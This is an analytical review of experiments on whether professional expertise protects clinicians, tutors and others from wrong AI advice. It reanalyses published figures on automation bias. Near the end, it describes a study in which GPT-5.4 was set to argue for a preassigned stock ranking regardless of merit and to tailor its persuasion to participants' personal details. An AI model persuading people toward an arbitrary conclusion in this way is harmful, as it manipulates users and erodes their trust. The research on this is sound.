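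The same ceiling casts doubt on Lee and Tok's evidence that distance is better at finding uncertain cases. At each threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, they replaced every output whose confidence fell below the threshold with the therapist's reference score, then measured the F1-score of the result. The average F1-score was 93.6 for distance and 82.9 for the ordinary probability. But if no distance-based confidence exceeds 58%, the procedure replaces all the outputs at the nine of 21 thresholds from 0.60 upwards, which guarantees a perfect score at each. A fair test would replace the same number of outputs under both methods.

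### Therapists against other health workers and students

Lee and Tok recruited 19 health professionals and ten students of medicine, nursing, therapy or related subjects. Only nine of the professionals were therapists with more than a year of experience in stroke rehabilitation. The rest included nurses, healthcare assistants and a doctor. Lee and Tok grouped them with the students as novices and do not report the students separately. After excluding two people for very short sessions or missing data, they had nine therapists and 18 novices.

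Everyone scored 14 videos alone with each version, then chose which cases to hand over to the AI based on its confidence, and finally scored the cases again while seeing the AI outputs. Lee and Tok planned for four of the 14 outputs to be wrong, which is about the network's normal error rate. Their results imply a slightly lower rate, between 22% and 25%. The counts below and the others' accuracy with numerical confidence are reconstructed from their percentages.

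| Group and version | Accuracy over all cases, alone → with AI | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists, numerical confidence | 71% → 69% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 21 of 96 (22%) |
| Therapists, distance | 80% → 77% | 16 of 32 (50%) | 12 of 94 (13%) |
| Others, numerical confidence | about 65% → 64% | 32 of 55 (58%) | 58 of 197 (29%) |
| Others, distance | 66% → 72% | 37 of 64 (58%) | 32 of 188 (17%) |

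Across both versions, therapists accepted 53% of wrong outputs and the others accepted 58%. This gap of five percentage points could easily be chance. Even if we treat every decision as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is, the results are compatible with therapists accepting anywhere from 20 points fewer wrong outputs to ten points more. They therefore don't rule out a gap as large as the one found in 2023.

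Therapists did differ from novices in how much the tool helped them. The distance version raised novices' accuracy by six points and lowered therapists' by three. Therapists were right in 80% of cases on their own, and the tool was right in about 75%, so they had little to gain from it and more right answers to lose. From one version to the other, novices improved by 8.3 points and therapists by 7.9. Lee and Tok suggest from this that AI outputs influenced novices more, but the two improvements are practically the same.

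The distance version did not make people much better at catching errors. The 27 participants accepted 55% of wrong outputs with distance and 58% with numerical confidence. The change was clearer for right outputs, of which they rejected 16% with distance and 27% with numerical confidence. This is still useful, since they became more willing to accept the tool's right answers without accepting more wrong ones. Lee and Tok report that distance raised the share of right decisions by 8.2 points, from 66.1% to 74.3%, but about four points of that difference existed before anyone saw an AI output.

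Some participants could also try out confidence thresholds before handing over cases, and see how accurate the network had been above each one. Lee and Tok report that this lowered overreliance by 3.6 percentage points with numerical confidence and 1.9 with distance. They measured overreliance as a share of all decisions, but the participants who tried out thresholds happened to see fewer wrong outputs. With numerical confidence, those participants accepted 56% of the wrong outputs they saw, compared with 59% for participants who didn't try out thresholds. With distance, the figures were 55% and 56%.

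The figures on changed answers, which appear in the paper's abstract, can't be right as they stand. With distance, participants supposedly changed 40% of their answers to right ones and 18% to wrong ones. That would have raised accuracy by at least 22 points, but Lee and Tok report a rise of three. Readers therefore can't work out how often therapists gave up a right answer in this experiment. The accepted wrong outputs in the table include cases where the therapist had made the same mistake alone.

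That may partly explain why therapists accepted about half of the wrong outputs here but only about a tenth in the 2024 experiment. Another possible reason is that the tool was right three times out of four instead of half the time, so people had better grounds for following it. Handing cases over to the AI in advance may also have committed some participants to its score before they saw it. If the tool's accuracy is the main reason, the 2023 and 2024 experiments overstated how well therapists would do in a clinic.

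### Less time on the video

In an early study, *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment*, seven therapists each scored 45 videos. For a third of the videos, they had only the video itself. For another third, they also had a predicted score, and for the rest, they had the score plus charts and still images that explained it.

The paper says that the full system increased trust, but the evidence is weak. Therapists rated their trust at 4.73 out of 7 with the full system, 4.60 with the video only and 3.83 with the score alone, and none of the differences was significant. If anything, the score alone seems to have lowered their trust, and adding explanations seems to have returned it to about the level they had with the video and no AI.

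The change in what they looked at was larger. With the full system, therapists spent 47 seconds per case watching the video, compared with 79 seconds when they had only the video. One said she had started to replay videos less and "relied more on analysis of the interface". This could be an early sign of automation bias, since the therapists were replacing some of their own observation with the tool's analysis. It could also be a sensible way to save effort if the measurements are good. The study can't show which, because the researchers did not separate cases with right outputs from cases with wrong ones. Therapists also agreed with one another more, with an F1-score of 71 compared with 66 for the video only, but as in 2023 this may partly reflect shared mistakes.

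The same therapist noticed that the tool's analysis of compensation did not account for some patients leaning their trunk to the side. She concluded that she could trust its range-of-motion scores more than its compensation scores. A layperson would probably not know that leaning to the side matters, let alone that the tool had missed it.

### What therapists ask for when they meet a new tool

Noticing such a weakness takes time with the tool, and therapists say they want that time. For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024), Lee, Choo and Thilarajah interviewed 12 health professionals (ten of them therapists with stroke rehabilitation experience) and four students. They showed the participants tutorial material on a stroke assessment tool and asked what else they would need before using it.

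Most participants struggled to say how accurate the tool should be. Those who gave a figure mostly said between 80% and 90%. A speech therapist thought 70% to 80% might be enough if a therapist made the final assessment, but wanted at least 95% if the tool worked alone. The network in the tutorial had F1-scores of 82 for range of motion and 77 for compensation, so it would have met only the lower requirements.

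Participants found such figures hard to interpret without more context. They wanted to know how often therapists agree with each other on the same task, and how well the tool performs on borderline cases and on particular conditions such as spasticity (abnormally stiff muscles). They also asked about benefits, such as time saved or better outcomes for patients. Several wanted a trial period, because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them over time. Some also wanted regular audits after the trial to check both the tool's outputs and whether therapists were using it correctly.

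After the tutorial, most people understood the tool only partly. Lee and colleagues asked the 16 participants to predict its three outputs for a new case (range of motion, smoothness and compensation). Three got all of them right, nine got two, and four got one or none. People with more experience of technology did no better, which suggests that such experience doesn't bring much understanding of how an assessment tool works. This matters for the 2023 comparison because the students in it reported more experience of technology than the therapists did.

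The therapists also ranked three kinds of explanation for onboarding. Similar patients received 36.7% of the ranking points, counterfactuals 35.0%, and salient features 28.3%. With ten therapists, the lead of similar patients over counterfactuals is probably a single point. The interviews show what therapists would like, but these researchers later tested only one item on their list, the map of similar patients, with the inconclusive result described above.

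### Has anyone replicated the gap?

A brief search found no study from outside this research group that showed physiotherapists or occupational therapists wrong AI outputs and measured how they responded, though one may exist. Recent work on stroke rehabilitation has other aims. *From Dyad to Triad* (2026) is about what stroke survivors, caregivers and clinicians need from explanations, and *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) is about building an assessment tool.

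So the evidence for a gap between therapists and laypeople still comes only from the 17 people in the 2023 experiment. The later studies do support the idea that wrong outputs can mislead therapists too. In both later experiments, therapists' overall accuracy was slightly lower with the AI than without it, whichever version they used.

The 2025 results also raise some doubt about the gap between therapists and laypeople. Therapists with an average of ten years' experience accepted wrong outputs nearly as often as people with little or no experience of stroke rehabilitation, who accepted 58% of them. The less experienced group had some training in health care, which might have protected them about as well as specialist experience would have. But it can only have protected them much if laypeople would accept far more than 58%.

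## Does clinical experience protect against wrong AI advice elsewhere in medicine?

Experience partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice, though not in every study. In most experiments that compared experienced clinicians with novices, the experienced clinicians were right more often after seeing wrong advice. But radiologists with an average of 15 years' experience still gave the wrong answer in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong, and in a study of endoscopists, the experts abandoned right answers about as often as their less expert colleagues did.

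These experiments compared clinicians with other clinicians or with students of the same profession, so they mostly test the effect of clinical experience. People with no clinical training might respond quite differently.

### What a review of 45 studies can and can't tell us

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI decision support. Researchers had examined expertise more often than any other factor. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two.

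These counts are weak evidence about overreliance, because non-experts can gain more from AI without being any easier to mislead. Suppose a tool is right in 80% of cases, while experts working alone are right in 85% and non-experts in 65%. Both groups correct half of their errors when the tool is right and abandon a fifth of their right answers when it is wrong. The experts' accuracy then rises by 2.6 percentage points and the non-experts' by 11.4, because non-experts have more errors to correct.

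Eleven studies looked at the decisions themselves. In four of them, experts followed the AI less often than non-experts. The other seven found no clear relation, although Jackson and colleagues cite only three of those seven. A study may find no clear relation because it is too small to detect one. None of the eleven found that experts followed the AI more often. If expertise made no difference, we would expect at least one or two to find this, so the counts suggest that experts follow AI somewhat less.

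People who follow AI advice less often are not necessarily better at resisting its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues name two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. One is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with 265 participants that compared radiologists with physicians from other specialties.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the mixed results to experts trusting AI less and accepting less of its advice. Experts therefore gain less when the AI is right and lose less when it is wrong, and whether this helps them overall depends on how good they are compared with the tool. An earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), with 456 participants, fits this account, since experts followed the AI less often than non-experts and improved less with it. Tschandl and colleagues concluded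 that experts who are confident in their first diagnosis should ignore AI support or not use it.

This account is sensible, but it could hold even if experts were only harder to persuade and no better at telling right advice from wrong. Jackson and colleagues themselves note that clinicians often could not reliably tell which recommendations to trust.

The review is also limited to studies with at least 30 participants, all of them health professionals with clinical knowledge relevant to the task. Its "non-experts" are typically trainees or doctors from other specialties, so it has no evidence about laypeople. The 2023 experiment with stroke therapists and university students does not meet these criteria, because it had fewer than 30 participants and included laypeople.

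The review also excluded 222 studies, almost five times as many as it kept, because they had fewer than 30 participants. Some of the most direct tests of how experienced clinicians respond to wrong outputs are that small.

### Do experienced clinicians lose less?

In the best-known of these tests, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

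| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. In the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said he expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

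The accuracy figures of about 80% and 20% come from different sets of mammograms, although people often describe them as a fall from one to the other. The radiologists did not read any of the mammograms without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The difference therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones, and the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

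Nobody measured the radiologists' accuracy on these cases without AI advice, so we also can't tell whether the experienced ones were harder to sway or just better at reading mammograms. Very experienced readers might have been right in 90% of the 12 cases on their own, and inexperienced readers in 40%. If both groups then abandoned half of their right answers and corrected none of their errors, they would end up at 45% and 20%, almost exactly the published figures. The true starting points were probably closer together, in which case experience did make readers harder to sway.

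Dratsch and colleagues did compare the groups directly in one situation, when the system suggested a category that was too high. Inexperienced readers followed these suggestions significantly more than both other groups did. Their average "degree of bias" was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. This comparison is stronger evidence than separate tests within each group, although the very experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA (2023).

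The middle group did only slightly better overall than the inexperienced one, perhaps because it had little more practice reading mammograms. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that the middle group had 5.4 years of experience on average, but only 13 months of that was in mammography, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The inexperienced readers had five months of mammography experience, and the very experienced ones had almost 11 years.

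Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that real systems make far fewer errors than the experiment's 12 in 40, and that nothing was at stake for the patients or the radiologists. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm such advice would do in routine screening.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI and once without, so their readings without AI serve as a baseline. In some of the scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery. The readers were grouped by experience, and each group gave 30 ratings of these scans.

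Without AI, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 19 times out of 30. When the AI gave a false alarm, they did so only seven times. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. All three groups were about equally accurate without AI, so differences in starting accuracy can't explain why the false alarm affected them differently.

The inexperienced readers were apparently just as willing as the others to call these scans unremarkable when nobody contradicted them. They lacked the ability, or perhaps the confidence, to stand by that judgment. But each group had only three readers, so one easily swayed reader could account for much of the drop.

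### Students and qualified radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had more participants but fewer answers from each. They recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones online and gave each person three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. Participants first judged whether each image showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally the AI's yes-or-no result for the whole examination, with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

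When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. The ratio between these falls is about the same as that between laypeople's and therapists' in the 2023 stroke experiment with salient features.

The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the ratio depends on how one averages the answers. Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy across examinations, so an examination that few people judged counts as much as one that many people judged. If every decision counts equally instead, students' accuracy fell from 55.5% (81 of 146) to 49.1% (26 of 53), and radiographers' from 60.6% (66 of 109) to 56.4% (22 of 39). Those are falls of 6.4 and 4.1 points, and the difference between them is about two points rather than about five.

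People judged single images before seeing the AI's verdict and whole examinations after it, so there are more decisions from before the verdict than after. People may do better once they have seen every view of a bone, which would hide some of the harm from wrong verdicts. This should affect both groups, though perhaps not equally.

Rainey and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between students and radiographers when the AI was wrong, and they did not test whether one group's accuracy fell more. Students reported changing their minds after the AI's verdict significantly more often than radiographers did (32.7% of cases versus 19.3%).

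When the AI was right, the radiographers' accuracy rose by 14.7 points, compared with 13.0 for students. If the radiographers had simply been more stubborn, they should have gained less than the students. They seem instead to have changed their minds less often but at better moments. This is only a hint, since people's reports of changing their minds may not match their answers.

### Experts can also reject advice that is right

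The clearest evidence that expertise does not always protect against wrong AI advice comes from a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Doctors inspect the lining with a camera for early signs of cancer, which are easy to miss. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, judged videos of these inspections. Each watched one set of videos first without AI and then with it, and a second set in the opposite order.

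Roser and colleagues counted how often endoscopists' answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when they had the AI. The percentages below come from these counts.

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, on videos where the AI was wrong | 52 of 112 (46%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Right answers abandoned when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Right alone, on videos where the AI was right | 457 of 640 (71%) | 183 of 240 (76%) |
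| Errors corrected when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right answers abandoned even though the AI was right | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |
| Accuracy over all videos, alone → with AI | 68% → 75% | 71% → 74% |

Experts abandoned 28% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and non-experts abandoned 29%. Roser and colleagues also found no significant difference in overreliance between the two groups. The expert figure is based on only 18 right answers, so a fairly large difference in either direction could have been missed.

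The experts do seem to have benefited less from the AI when it was right. They corrected 28% of their errors in those cases, compared with 38% for non-experts, and their small lead in overall accuracy disappeared. Roser and colleagues suggest that experts were averse to following an algorithm and preferred their own judgment. When the researchers asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, many could say only that it "did not feel right".

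Roser and colleagues also report that, when the AI was right, experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one (p = 0.042). They give the same p-value for the finding that non-experts were more likely to switch from wrong to right. The two findings are probably the same result, because a chi-square test of a single table reproduces that p-value. In that table, experts switched from right to wrong five times and from wrong to right 16 times, while non-experts did so six and 70 times. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of 0.06, and even that doesn't account for the experts' answers coming from only four people.

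Holding on to a first impression does not explain why a doctor would switch from a right answer to a wrong one while the AI shows the right one. The doctor may just have changed their mind after watching the video again.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of the same pattern. The tool in this study highlights behaviours in a child's medical notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, two with the tool and two without. When the tool was wrong, participants who had not completed their medical training were right in 0% of cases, compared with 67% for those who had. When the tool was right, the trainees did better than the trained clinicians, at 69% compared with 56%.

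Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but can make people too sceptical of good advice. They have far too little data to support either claim. Only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion. Trained clinicians got four of their six right and trainees got none of their four right, a difference with a p-value of 0.08 on Fisher's exact test. When the suggestion was right, trainees made only two more correct decisions than trained clinicians, 11 of 16 compared with nine of 16.

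In one of the two cases where the tool was wrong, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence that gave away the diagnosis. Six of the ten decisions came from that case. Anyone who noticed the sentence could easily have caught the error without relying on clinical experience.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could each change the result.

| Task | Groups compared | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Answer without AI to compare with? |
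|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Radiologists with five months, 13 months or almost 11 years of mammography | 30% (after ten right ones) | No |
| Brain arteries | Inexperienced, moderately and very experienced readers | 50% | Yes, from a separate reading |
| X-rays of the arm and hand | Students and qualified radiographers | 43% | Yes, given just before the AI output |
| Barrett's oesophagus | Endoscopists with about ten or 15 years of practice | 15% | Yes, from an earlier viewing |
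| Autism referral | Clinicians with and without completed medical training | 24% | No, except from other participants |

Researchers use the word "expert" for people with very different levels of experience. In Roser and colleagues' study, the non-experts had practised for ten years on average and saw about 60 patients with Barrett's oesophagus a year, while the experts had practised for 15 years and saw about 71. That gap might be too small to show whether expertise protects against wrong AI advice. The gap was much larger between the radiologists with five months of mammography experience and those with almost 11 years, and their results also differed much more.

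The autism study grouped people by whether they had completed their medical training. A doctor can complete that training without ever assessing a child for autism, so the comparison mostly tests general clinical training. The same is true of the wound diagnosis study that Leroy and colleagues cite, which seems to be the one Kücking and colleagues published in 2024. In that study, certified training and experience at the level of a physician significantly reduced agreement with wrong AI recommendations but did not eliminate it.

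Comparisons between specialties have a different problem, because specialists may be so good at the task that advice can hardly change their results. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine reviewed the same cases. The radiologists were already right on most of them, which left little room for correct advice to help. That would make AI look more useful for the other doctors even if both groups weighed the advice the same way. The analysis covered only six cases and the researchers recruited fewer doctors than planned, so they may have missed small differences between the groups.

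How often the tool is wrong should matter too. In the Barrett's study, the AI was right in 85% of decisions and experts working without it were right in 71%, so experts who could not tell which outputs were wrong had good reason to follow the AI.

A high error rate gives people more chances to notice that something is amiss, but experienced people don't necessarily become suspicious faster. Rainey and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in AI from 0 to 5 before and after the experiment. Students' average rating fell from 4.1 to 3.4 and radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2, so both groups lost 0.7 points after using a tool that was wrong on nine examinations out of 21. (Some participants dropped out before the second rating, which makes the comparison less exact.)

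Whether people form their own answer before seeing the AI's may explain some of the largest effects. Rainey and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before they saw anything from the AI. The mammography readers and the clinicians in the autism study saw the AI's suggestion while forming their first opinion, and accuracy was lowest in these two experiments, at 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 0% for trainees. Writing down an answer first at least lets people know when they disagree with the AI. If they see the suggestion first, they may never work out what they would have thought without it. The order may matter more for novices, because they are slower to form a view of their own.

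But the order can't be the whole explanation, because the readers in the aneurysm study also rated every scan without AI, and the inexperienced ones still accepted most of the false alarms. In the one study Jackson and colleagues found that tested the order directly, clinicians performed better when they saw the recommendation before making their own assessment. People who decide first may stick to their mistakes as well as their right answers.

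Finally, the AI's errors were much easier to spot in some studies than in others. The false alarms in the brain scans included an infundibulum (a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off) and a fenestration (where an artery splits in two for a short stretch). Both are normal variations that can look like an aneurysm. A very experienced reader has probably seen many of them and can identify what the AI marked, which makes the false alarm easy to dismiss.

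In the Barrett's study, the videos that the AI got wrong were also hard for people. On their own, experts were right on only 43% of them, compared with 76% of the videos that the AI got right, and non-experts did no worse than experts on the hard ones. Many of the false alarms on the most difficult videos involved irregular surfaces that may have looked like early cancer. An expert who was unsure about such a video had no firm reason to reject the AI's answer, and may have thought it confirmed a doubt they already had.

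Errors of omission can be even harder to catch, because the screen shows nothing to examine and reject. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers were professionals doing their usual work, but the researchers had deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally meet.

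AI tools for stroke assessment probably make both obvious errors and ambiguous ones. An experienced therapist should be able to dismiss a plainly wrong score, much as an experienced reader dismisses a harmless variation in an artery. But if the tool is wrong about a patient the scoring guide doesn't clearly cover, a therapist with 20 years of practice may not be much more likely to catch the error than one with two.

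## Are people with no professional training misled more often than professionals?

People with no professional training are probably misled more often, but the gap was small in the best comparison available. When tutors and people from outside tutoring judged the same material with the same AI labels, the untrained group accepted about 80% of the wrong labels and the tutors about 70%. But the untrained group also rejected fewer correct labels, and because most labels were correct, they scored higher than the tutors.

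Comparisons between clinicians can't answer this question, because even the least experienced of them have had some professional schooling.

### Tutors and non-tutors with the same AI labels

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through the site Prolific to judge how tutors had praised students for solving a maths problem. They defined effective praise as praise that names something the student did and credits effort rather than talent, so "good job" doesn't count. Two senior tutors set the reference answers, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

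Everyone completed a training module and then judged five sets of 20 responses. One set came without AI. In the other four, participants saw GPT-4's label of the praise as effective or not, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted phrases, or both. Chen and colleagues chose the responses so that four labels in every 20 were wrong. The first five labels were always right, so that people wouldn't lose confidence in the AI early.

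| What participants saw | Errors where the AI was wrong: tutors / online participants | Errors where the AI was right: tutors / online participants | Overall accuracy: tutors / online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% | 69.6% / 71.4% |
| Label only | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% | 70.3% / 74.2% |
| Label and written reasons | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% | 72.6% / 74.8% |
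| Label and highlights | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% | 70.7% / 76.2% |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% | 72.9% / 76.8% |

Chen and colleagues count every error on a wrongly labelled response as overreliance. This overstates the labels' influence, because both groups got more than half of these responses wrong without seeing any label. Seeing only the label raised the error rate by 21.9 points for online participants and 14.4 for tutors. The two groups started with almost the same error rate, so the smaller increase for tutors means they were harder to sway.

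This is firmer evidence than Lee and Chew's experiment with 17 people could provide, because each participant saw 16 wrong labels and Chen and colleagues compared the two groups directly, with each person as one data point. Tutors made significantly fewer errors on wrong labels in three of the four AI versions. In the fourth, which gave written reasons alone, the gap was five points and could easily be chance. The published averages of 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for online participants understate the gap because they include the set without AI. Over the four AI versions alone, the averages are about 70% and 80%.

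Age probably doesn't explain why professionals were harder to mislead in both experiments. The therapists in the 2023 experiment were mostly older than the students, but the professionals in this one were younger than the online participants, with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

The tutors were less clearly experts at this task, since they were no more accurate than the online participants when working alone. The training module may have taught everyone enough to remove the tutors' advantage, or the tutors' earlier training may not have covered praise in much depth. Either way, it's hard to argue that they resisted the wrong labels because they knew more about good praise.

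### How the group that accepts more errors can score higher

Few labels were wrong, so accepting the wrong ones lowered overall accuracy only slightly. In a set of 20 responses with labels only, online participants made about 0.4 more errors than tutors on the four responses with wrong labels and about 1.2 fewer on the 16 with correct labels. Overall, they got about 0.8 more answers right than tutors, a difference of 3.9 percentage points.

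The result would change with a worse tool. If a share *p* of the labels is right, the tutors' lead in percentage points is

lead = 9.5·(1 − *p*) − 7.2·*p*

where 9.5 is the gap between the groups on wrong labels and 7.2 the gap on right ones. The lead is zero when about 57% of labels are right. With a tool that was right in 37.5% of cases, like the one Lee and Chew used, the tutors would have finished about three points ahead. With one that was right in 90% of cases, they would have finished more than five points behind. (This assumes that people would accept labels at the same rates whatever the tool's accuracy, which is doubtful if they notice many mistakes.)

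Someone who copied every label without reading the responses would have scored 80%, more than either group averaged with any version. Overreliance may be acceptable in a task like this one, where the tool is fairly accurate and the stakes are low. It is harder to accept if the errors people miss are the dangerous ones.

### Better judgment, or just less willingness to follow?

The tutors accepted fewer wrong labels and fewer right ones, so they may only have been more reluctant to follow the AI in general. Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating skill from caution, offers a check. It uses the measure d′:

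d′ = z(share of right labels accepted) − z(share of wrong labels accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A person who can't tell right labels from wrong ones accepts both equally often and gets a d′ of 0, however cautious they are. With labels only, tutors accepted 79.4% of right labels and 66.0% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.41. Online participants accepted 86.6% and 75.5%, which gives 0.42. The two groups were about equally able to tell right labels from wrong ones, but the tutors accepted fewer of both.

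Chen and colleagues suggest that tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. If they were confident, their confidence was misplaced, because tutors working alone were right about 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the labels.

Professional forecasters seem to make a similar mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that they relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and that this hurt their accuracy. The professionals worked in national security, according to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg. Laypeople gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

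The forecasters lost accuracy because they under-relied on good advice, so we can't infer from their result whether they would have spotted bad advice.

### Art and skin lesions

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) includes data on both an untrained group and a professional group, though the two did different tasks. It reanalyses public data from five experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. In one, 244 people without special expertise each made 24 judgments about art. In another, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience each classified 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatology data come from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). In both experiments, the AI advice was wrong five times.

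| | Art, non-experts | Dermatology, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Fall in percentage points | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Right answers abandoned when the advice was wrong | 33% | 15% |
| Errors corrected when the advice was right | 31% | 10% |

Non-experts' accuracy fell by 17.2 points and dermatologists' by 7.1. With so many participants, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups started with almost identical accuracy, so the dermatologists didn't lose less merely because they had fewer right answers to lose.

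Liu calls this difference descriptive and warns against attributing it to professional training, because both the task and the people changed between the two experiments. Dermatologists judging lesions are doing their own job, while most people have little experience of judging art and few reasons to defend a first impression. The dermatologists were also older, with an average age of 44 compared with 30. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need laypeople and dermatologists to judge the same lesions.

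Another of the five datasets shows how much the task alone can matter. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 people from Prolific, accuracy on the cases with wrong advice fell by only 1.6 points, from 47.3% to 45.7%, a smaller drop than the dermatologists had. The drops for the two non-expert groups, the trip planners and the art group, differed by 15.6 points, which is more than the difference between the art group and the dermatologists.

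The last two rows of the table show the same pattern as the tutors' results. People in the art experiment who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about a third of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Dermatologists switched much less often, and if anything slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Neither group seems to have been good at recognising which advice to take. The comparison between right and wrong advice is rough, because the two were given on different cases, and the cases with wrong advice may have left people less sure of themselves.

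In the art experiment, the people who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the advice was right (correlation −0.42). Liu concludes that researchers should report how people perform both when the advice is wrong and when it is right. The correlation was weaker among dermatologists.

Liu also ran a chess experiment in which one group's AI was right 80% of the time for 20 moves and then only 20% of the time for the last ten. The share of advantageous moves fell from 69.6% to 20.8% in the first five moves after the change, then rose to 32.8% in the next five. The players' own first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not get worse to a comparable degree. They had apparently learned to follow the AI and were slow to stop. The experiment had no professional group, so it can't show whether experts would have adjusted sooner.

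### Investors who consider themselves less expert

When a question has no right answer, researchers can measure how easily advice changes people's minds without judging whether the change was correct. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. They chose the stocks so that any order was defensible, and assigned the AI one of the six possible orders in advance. The AI argued for that order whatever the participant thought.

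Of the 152 people who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors, 52.0% changed their ranking, compared with 38.6% of the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less expert group also moved further towards the AI's ranking. These differences are in the same direction as the tutoring results, but none remained significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, and they had not planned the analysis in advance.

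Two of the three other differences that remained significant concerned influence and confidence. People with less expertise felt more influenced by the AI (5.14 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.29 for the more expert group), and their confidence in their ranking rose more (by 8.8 points out of 100, compared with 4.0). The AI argued for an order picked without regard to merit, so nobody learned from its choice which order was best, although the discussion may have helped people think through the evidence.

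The more expert investors also rated the AI as significantly more ethical and sincere, but they followed its advice less. Greater trust in an AI does not always mean greater willingness to follow it, among experienced people as well.

This study is only indirect evidence about laypeople. Everyone in it had bought stocks before, and the researchers grouped participants by how they described themselves, so someone overconfident about investing might well count as an expert. The way the AI argued seems to have mattered more than expertise. When the researchers gave it participants' personal details and told it to tailor its arguments to those details, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable sign that expertise protected people from this.

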